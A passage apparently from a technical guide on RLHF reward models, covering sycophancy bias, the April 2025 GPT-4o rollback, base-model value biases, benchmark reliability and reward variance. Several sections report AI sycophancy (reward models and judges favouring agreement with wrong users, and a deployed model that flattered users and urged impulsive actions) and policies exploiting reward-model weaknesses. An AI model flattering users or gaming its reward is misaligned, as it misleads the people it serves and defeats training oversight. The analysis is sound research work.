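Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can rule out this kind of substitution, because the trained policy may write responses unlike those in the set. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule it out. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. The same check would make sense for NVIDIA's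 negative weight on verbosity.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues trace it to the preference labels. If labellers favour responses that confirm the user's beliefs, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and training a language model to increase that score makes it agree more often.

Fein and colleagues measured this with questions for which each reward model already gave the correct option the highest score. They then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt and checked how often the model scored that answer highest.

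| Reward model | Agreed with a correct user | Agreed with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |

The choice of reward model matters because some models agree with mistaken users much more often than others. Ai2's model agreed with correct users almost every time but also agreed with most of the mistaken ones, while the best Skywork model agreed with fewer than a quarter of the mistaken ones.

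LLM judges may favor sycophancy more than reward models do. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, the judges chose the more sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and a similar rate for reward models. A developer who replaces human labels with an LLM judge's could therefore add sycophancy to the data. However, the users in this test were expressing opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, rather than making factual errors.

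The corrections that work for length don't work well for sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction associated with agreement, the reward models either agreed less with correct users as well as wrong ones, or got worse in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues' extra training pairs raised reward models' disagreement with people on sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which deducts points for agreement when the user's belief is false. They derive the smallest deduction that stops agreement from becoming more common. If all agreeing responses to a prompt have one score and all correcting responses have a lower one, the deduction equals the difference between the two scores. The policy then agrees with false beliefs as often as it did before training. To apply this correction, the developer has to know which prompts contain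 a false belief and which responses endorse it. That is feasible for questions with known answers but hard in open conversation.

A developer who compares only the average scores of responses that agree with the user and those that don't can also miss the problem. Shapira and colleagues show that strong optimization can make agreement more common when a few agreeing responses score extremely high, even if agreeing responses score lower on average.

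### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it soon withdrew because of sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day.

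The only new reward signal OpenAI identified was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the model's sycophancy. The update also included changes related to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believed that all the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't explain what the primary signal was or how much weight each signal had. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more generally that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

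An invented example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering reply, while user ratings put the flattering reply 1.5 points ahead. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings 0.3, the correction scores 0.25 points higher overall. If both have a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores 0.25 points higher, so training pushes the policy toward flattery even though neither signal has changed.

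OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Those user trials normally include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly relied on the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

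### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model inherits some biases from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used 54 variations of a simple prompt to compare ten leading openly available reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and the others on Meta's Llama 3 family. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst.

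The researchers used each reward model to score single words as answers, then ranked the words by score. Psychologists had already sorted the words into categories. These included agency words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words about relationships with other people, such as "love" and "friends".

On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which the researchers call a medium effect.

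The difference also appeared among the highest-scoring words. The top ten for Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they favored agency only relative to Gemma-based models. On a second word list, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher on positive prompts, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The results for negative prompts were less consistent.

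To find the source, Christian and colleagues measured how likely the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, were to answer the prompts with each of 82 nouns. The same pattern appeared in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions, which had not been trained on preferences.

They also compared the models across their whole shared vocabulary, using a relative of DPO's implicit reward. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the word's score is:

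$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the comparison. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and only a formatting symbol scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

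The ten public reward models differed in more than their base models, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. In one pair of runs, on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In other runs, on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different collection, more data reduced the gap further, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it.

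A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has only about 10,000 pairs, which may leave much of a base model's influence in place, though Christian and colleagues didn't test NVIDIA's model.

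Single-word tests are good evidence that the base model affects the score. Researchers can score every possible answer, so the results don't depend on which responses a model happens to generate, and the words differ in meaning but hardly at all in length or format.

The tests are much weaker evidence about full responses. A 300-word answer about choosing a career can mention both success and family, and its accuracy and clarity may affect the score far more than the balance between them. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but that is still very short. Nobody in this study trained policies with the two kinds of reward model to see whether their advice differed. The tests also compare reward models with each other, not with people, so they can't show whether Llama or Gemma is closer to what people value.

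### How a bias spreads

A filtered dataset can pass a reward model's bias to models that have no other connection with that reward model. Suppose one developer generates answers and publishes the ones that a reward model scores highly, and another developer uses this dataset for SFT. If the filter raised the share of answers with lists from 50% to 70%, the second developer's model learns to write lists in about 70% of its answers. If the dataset leaves out the scores and the rejected answers, the second developer can't easily tell that the filter caused this.

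The bias grows if the second developer uses a similar reward model to filter the new model's answers. Under the same assumptions, keeping the better of two answers, which is the lightest possible filtering, raises the share from 70% to 86%. A third round of the same filtering raises it to 96%.

A popular scorer can have this effect on many datasets at once. If ten developers filter their data with unrelated reward models, some of the biases will probably cancel out when the datasets are combined, but not if all ten use the same model. Even reward models with different names may not be independent, because many open ones share training data or a base model. Many of the leading ones were trained on the Skywork collection that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined.

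Reward models can also favour the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and correlated this with its reward score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size for some language models, some positive and some negative. Filtering with a reward model could therefore keep more text in one language model's style, and a later reward model trained on that text might learn to prefer that style.

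### Losing good but unusual answers

Selection also removes good answers that the reward model scores too low. Suppose 10% of the answers to the question about the blue sky tell a short story to explain it, and these are as good as the others but score half a standard deviation lower on average. If the developer sets the threshold half a standard deviation above the average for ordinary answers, the filter keeps 31% of the ordinary answers and 16% of the stories, so the share of stories falls from 10% to about 5%.

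Best-of-n can reduce variety more because it depends on the order of the scores, not the size of the gap. If every story scored even slightly lower than every ordinary answer, best-of-4 would choose a story only when all four candidates were stories, which would happen once in 10,000 prompts. Random variation in the scores makes real cases less extreme. A developer can preserve more variety by keeping several good answers per prompt or by choosing at random among those above a threshold.

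Repeated training on synthetic data can reduce the variety of a model's output even without a reward model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and the models gradually got worse. Keeping a tenth of the original human data in each round made the decline much smaller. Rare content can disappear by chance alone. If 1% of a model's answers are of some unusual kind, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a model trained only on that sample would have no examples of that kind to learn from.

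Selection can prevent the decline in quality. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Beyond Model Collapse*, both in theory and in experiments on a mathematical task and news summaries. They found that even an imperfect checker can prevent the decline if it is good enough at telling better examples from worse ones. For example, if 70% of a model's answers are correct, a filter that keeps 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones produces a dataset that is 84% correct. This may help explain why NVIDIA's models kept improving over several rounds of synthetic data.

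A dataset can become less varied even as it becomes more accurate. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model learns only from outputs selected for a high reward. In the paper's theory, the average reward rises towards its maximum and differences in reward between outputs shrink to zero. Everything that scores below the maximum eventually disappears, including good answers that the reward model underrates. Adding real data in every round keeps the model closer to the original range of outputs, but results in a lower average reward.

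## Testing a reward model before relying on it

The surest test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people whether the policy improved. That takes a lot of computation and many human votes, so developers usually start with a cheaper test on responses whose quality they already know. The reward model scores a better and a worse response to each prompt, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the better one higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its test takes about 8 minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters.

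High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful. The test responses may differ from those the policy writes. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of the gaps between them affects reinforcement learning too.

### How RewardBench stopped being informative

Ai2 released RewardBench in 2024, and it became the standard test for reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) describes it as 2,985 prompts with two responses each, in four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Some pairs contain a correct program and a buggy one. Others test whether a reward model gives the higher score to a refusal when the request is harmful and to an answer when the request only sounds harmful.

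Nemotron-4-340B-Reward led the benchmark in June 2024 with 92.0%. NVIDIA's model card lists its category scores as 95.8% on Chat, 87.1% on Chat-Hard, 91.5% on Safety and 93.7% on Reasoning. Other models soon passed it, and within about a year several open reward models scored 95% or more, which made it hard to tell them apart by score.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* surveyed 31 leading open reward models and found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% didn't reliably bring higher scores on newer benchmarks. It also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or trained on very similar data. Having many models near the top of the ranking was therefore weak evidence of progress.

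In the Skywork team's results, a higher RewardBench score did not always mean better performance on other benchmarks. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0% on RewardBench, while the team's own smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2%. On the other six benchmarks, the small model averaged 68.6% and the larger one 67.0%. A developer choosing between them by RewardBench score would have picked a model 45 times as large that did slightly worse on average on the other benchmarks.

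### Testing with real votes

Frick and colleagues tested nine popular reward models on the result developers care about, which is whether people prefer the policies trained with them. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used each reward model's scores to build a separate set of preference pairs. The chosen response had the highest score, and the rejected response came from a random position in the ranking. They then used DPO to train one policy on each set of pairs and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days.

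| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Parameters | Policy's Arena score | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70 billion | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene | 8 billion | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 1204 | +26 |
| None (the starting model) | – | 1178 | 0 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | 1172 | −6 |

Four of the nine policies, including the one trained on Nemotron's labels, scored slightly below the model they started from, but the differences were within the margin of error of about 10 points either way. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, which means that people would prefer it only about 55% of the time. A larger reward model didn't always help, since the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model led to a better policy than the 20-billion-parameter one.

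Among these nine models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. This could easily have happened by chance, because Frick and colleagues had deliberately picked models that scored well on RewardBench, so the differences between scores were small. The experiment also used only one starting policy, which Meta had already trained on preferences. Nemotron's labels may have been more useful in NVIDIA's own pipeline, where the policy had just finished SFT.

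The researchers used the votes to find which inexpensive tests would have predicted the ranking, and released those tests as Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people. The other contains 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, and 32 responses to each prompt from a single model. These responses include mistakes that language models make naturally, whereas some benchmarks use errors planted deliberately.

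Accuracy on individual human votes best predicted the Arena scores. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models in the same order as people had almost no relation to those scores. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation that reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, so strength elsewhere doesn't make up for it. With nine reward models and many possible measures, some of that correlation could be due to chance.

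In the checkable part of PPE, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward picked the correct program over an incorrect one only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, even though it scored 93.7% in a RewardBench category that includes code. The lower figure is easier to believe because NVIDIA had left programming prompts out of its human ratings.

### Separating substance from style

When a strong model writes the better response in a test pair and a weak model writes the worse one, a reward model can pass by recognizing the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoided this in most of its pairs by having GPT-4o write both responses, one with an error. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence that said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with the incorrect term "entanglement" in place of "superposition",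 and 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect sentence.

The researchers prepared each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. They then compared every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one. A comparison is easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong response is more elaborate.

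| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first Skywork model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models in the original test, but it did worse than guessing on hard comparisons, where style favoured the wrong answer. On hard maths comparisons, it was right only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR, a chat model that the researchers also used as a scorer, had the opposite bias and did better when the correct answer was the plainer one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later tested the newer Skywork model and found a much smaller gap in accuracy between normal and hard comparisons.

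Nemotron did better than most on hard comparisons, which fits NVIDIA's claim that separate ratings help to distinguish quality from length. But when Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted its correctness and verbosity ratings, right and wrong responses formed distinct groups only for safety prompts. They overlapped heavily in maths and code, so a developer who filtered on the correctness rating alone would still keep many wrong answers.

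RM-Bench may predict training results better than RewardBench does, but the evidence is thin. The RM-Bench paper compared four reward models with the policies trained from them using PPO, on maths, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.51, so neither is significant by the usual standard. The paper used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, because most code has similar formatting. Choosing the measure by task in this way makes a good correlation easier to find.

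### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, Ai2's successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts. Most come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them instead of the 50% it would score with two answers. A reward model might do well on questions it has already seen, so about 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, and Malik and colleagues checked that none overlapped with twenty common tests of language models.

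Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the right answer above three wrong answers instead of one. If a model had a 90% chance of scoring the right answer above any one wrong answer, and the three comparisons were independent, it would put the right answer first only 73% of the time.

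There are six domains:

- **Factuality:** the wrong answers contain factual errors, often deep in the text.
- **Precise instruction following:** only one answer obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u". A program checks this.
- **Maths:** the problems run from school geometry to university calculus, and the researchers checked every example by hand.
- **Safety:** the reward model has to recognize when a response should comply and when it should refuse.
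- **Focus:** the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question.
- **Ties:** several answers are equally correct, as with "Name a color of the rainbow".

The last domain needs its own scoring rule. Every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 5.0 and 3.0, and the wrong answer "brown" 2.5. The order is right, but the gap of 0.5 between "green" and "brown" is smaller than the gap of 2.0 between "red" and "green". Reinforcement learning with these scores would do more to make the policy always answer "red" than to stop it answering "brown".

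The next table compares two scalar reward models with three LLM judges from the paper's list of leading models. The number of prompts is in brackets, and the overall score weights each domain equally.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | INF-ORM 70B | LMUnit 72B (judge) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | Claude Opus 4 (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | 84.6 | 74.1 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
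| Precise instructions (160) | 66.3 | 41.9 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths (183) | 77.6 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety (450) | 96.7 | 96.4 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus (495) | 98.4 | 90.3 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties (102) | 81.2 | 86.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Overall | 84.1 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The Skywork model had the highest overall score in the paper, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 86.5% for an experimental version trained on more data. These results are from 2025, and the judges in particular are now several generations old, so a developer choosing a scorer should look for newer figures.

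The differences between domains will probably last longer. Gemini did best in maths by a wide margin, perhaps because a judge that writes out its reasoning can solve the problem before grading the answers. Scalar models tended to do better on safety and focus. Both kinds did poorly on precise instructions, which are better checked with a program anyway. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each judge and reported the better result. One prompt asked for the best of the four answers, and the other asked for a separate rating of each from 1 to 10. With separate ratings, judges often gave several answers the same number, which makes the answers hard to rank.

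Even good reward models can score near chance on harder pairs. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,147 pairs from RewardBench 2, PPE and HelpSteer3, chosen because they had complicated instructions, flawed reasoning, or a worse response that looked better on the surface. Scalar and generative reward models scored about 44–50%, and judges that first wrote a rubric reached about 58%. These scores are low partly because the researchers looked for pairs that would mislead a scorer. Judges did better with rubrics written by people than with their own, by a margin of 27%, so a test of a rubric-based scorer should check the rubrics as well as the final verdicts.

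### Good at selecting, poor at teaching

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's usefulness in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they used Tülu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model whose only post-training was SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks in maths, programming, factual questions and other areas. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

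The set-up helped produce this strong result. The reward models ranged from very bad to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The researchers also chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The prediction is therefore likely to be less reliable for a developer filtering a strong model's output.

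For reinforcement learning, the same policy was trained with PPO separately using each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of benchmarks, so its scores can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own lineage, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
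| Two from the policy's own lineage, trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three made deliberately bad with reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Within the top group, a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 made almost no difference to the policy trained with it. The best policy scored 60.7, and its reward model scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, so a low score is a good reason to reject one, but above some modest level, a higher score did not predict a better policy.

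The researchers reported the best version of each policy from several training runs. This probably hides some differences between the reward models, since a fragile one may need more careful settings or earlier stopping to reach the same peak performance.

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16, yet the most accurate of them raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage, meaning that both start from the same model or close relatives. A more distant common ancestor isn't enough, because the Tülu and Llama Instruct models both come from Llama 3.1 8B Base. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty.

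This effect is large, but it was measured with only three reward models and one policy, and the paper doesn't establish the cause. Malik and colleagues separately found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This shows that lineage affects the scores, but it doesn't explain why lineage would affect training so much.

A ready-made reward model chosen from a public ranking may work well for filtering but fail in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers take the method behind a high-scoring reward model, including its training data, and apply it to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

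### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Reinforcement learning needs scores that differ noticeably between the responses a policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent responses from the policy $\pi$ to the same prompt $x$. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, the variance is close to zero, even if the scores rank them perfectly.

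Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four answers, listed here from best to worst, and two reward models score them on the same scale from −1 to 1.

| | Scores | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.20, −0.50 | 5 of 6 | 0.3125 |

The first model would win on any accuracy benchmark, but it gives the policy almost no reason to change. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

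$$\text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

when everything else is equal. The variance here differs by a factor of 2,500, so the minimum training time is about 14 times as long with the first model. The proof works by showing that when the variance is low, the gradient is small and can't grow quickly, so the policy's weights hardly move. Real quality improves slowly too, because it can't rise unless the policy changes.

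The same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another, because the policies generate different responses. A benchmark with a fixed set of responses can't measure this. Variance also helps explain why accuracy predicted results for best-of-n better than for PPO, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and would work perfectly with the first model. Low variance might also be part of the reason lineage mattered, although Malik and colleagues didn't test that.

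The theory simplifies by assuming exact gradients, and its results comparing particular reward models also assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a real language model. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory, including experiments with GRPO, which might seem to avoid the problem because it divides by the standard deviation. In some experiments, training with a higher-variance reward model even produced a better policy than training with the true reward.

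High variance in a reward model's scores is useful only if the scores are also accurate. Random scores can vary a great deal, and a reward model that scores flattering responses much higher than others will quickly train a model to flatter. A developer needs both variance and accuracy, and can measure variance easily because it requires no labels.

### Checks for each job

Public benchmarks are good for ruling out bad reward models. To choose among the rest, a developer needs new human labels on prompts and responses from the project. With 400 labelled pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. People often agree with each other only about three-quarters of the time, which limits how high the measured accuracy can go.

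To compare two reward models, people need to label only the pairs on which the models disagree, because the other pairs can't show which model is better. If the models disagree on 80 of 400 pairs, labeling those 80 costs about $80 at $1 per label. However, this method doesn't reveal mistakes that both models make. Given Frick and colleagues' finding about weak categories, it makes sense to spread the labels across every important type of prompt and look at the worst result as well as the average.

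Filtering applies one threshold to responses to different prompts, and pairwise accuracy doesn't measure whether scores are comparable across prompts. To test a reward model for this use, people should rate a sample of individual responses from both sides of the threshold without knowing which ones passed. If 90% of the kept responses are acceptable but so are 85% of the deleted ones, most of what the filter removes is good data. The developer should also compare the kept and deleted responses for length, formatting and type of prompt, and train a control model on randomly chosen responses.

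To test a reward model that will rank responses, the developer should have it build pairs by the intended rule, such as pairing the best and worst of several responses from the real policy, and then have people label those pairs. If answers can be checked, a test like PPE's is also useful. The developer samples 32 responses per prompt, has the reward model choose among the first 2, 4, 8 and so on, and records how often the choice is correct. If accuracy stops rising at 8, sampling more responses wastes computation, and if accuracy falls after that, sampling more makes the results worse. The best final check is a small DPO run followed by human comparisons.

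For reinforcement learning, a developer should start with a reward model from the same lineage as the policy. The developer should then measure its reward variance on the training prompts by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing the spread of their scores with the spread across all prompts. A short trial run can then show whether people prefer the new policy. The developer should repeat this human comparison during the full run, because the policy's responses will drift away from those tested earlier.

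A policy under training searches, in effect, for responses that the reward model overrates, so it is worth doing that search first. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe a method called REFORM that uses the reward model to find its own mistakes. To find bad responses with high scores, they train a language model on reversed preference labels so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, this model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

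$$r(x,y_{\le i}) + \alpha\log\pi^-(y_i\,|\,x,y_{<i})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the text so far, and $\pi^-$ is the probability that the badly trained model gives the token. The second term keeps the text fluent, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. To find good responses with low scores, the researchers start from a well-trained model and steer it towards tokens that lower the score.

They apply this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicts most confidently. A new bad response counts as a failure if it scores above the original good one, and a new good response counts as one if it scores below the original bad one. They add these failures to the training data with the corrected order and retrain the reward model.

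On two safety datasets, the retrained models were on average less easily fooled by padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelled harmful words. The researchers report no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs. Simpler searches, such as random edits, could also find bad responses with high scores, but they mostly missed good responses with low scores.

The method may mislabel responses because it assumes that a response is good or bad based on which model wrote it. Steering that model towards unusual scores could change the quality of what it writes. Pathmanathan and Huang had GPT-4 and Gemini check the labels in their evaluation, but they retrained on the automatic labels to save money. They suggest that developers have people label the responses the search finds, which would keep the reward model from learning new mistakes from wrongly labelled examples.
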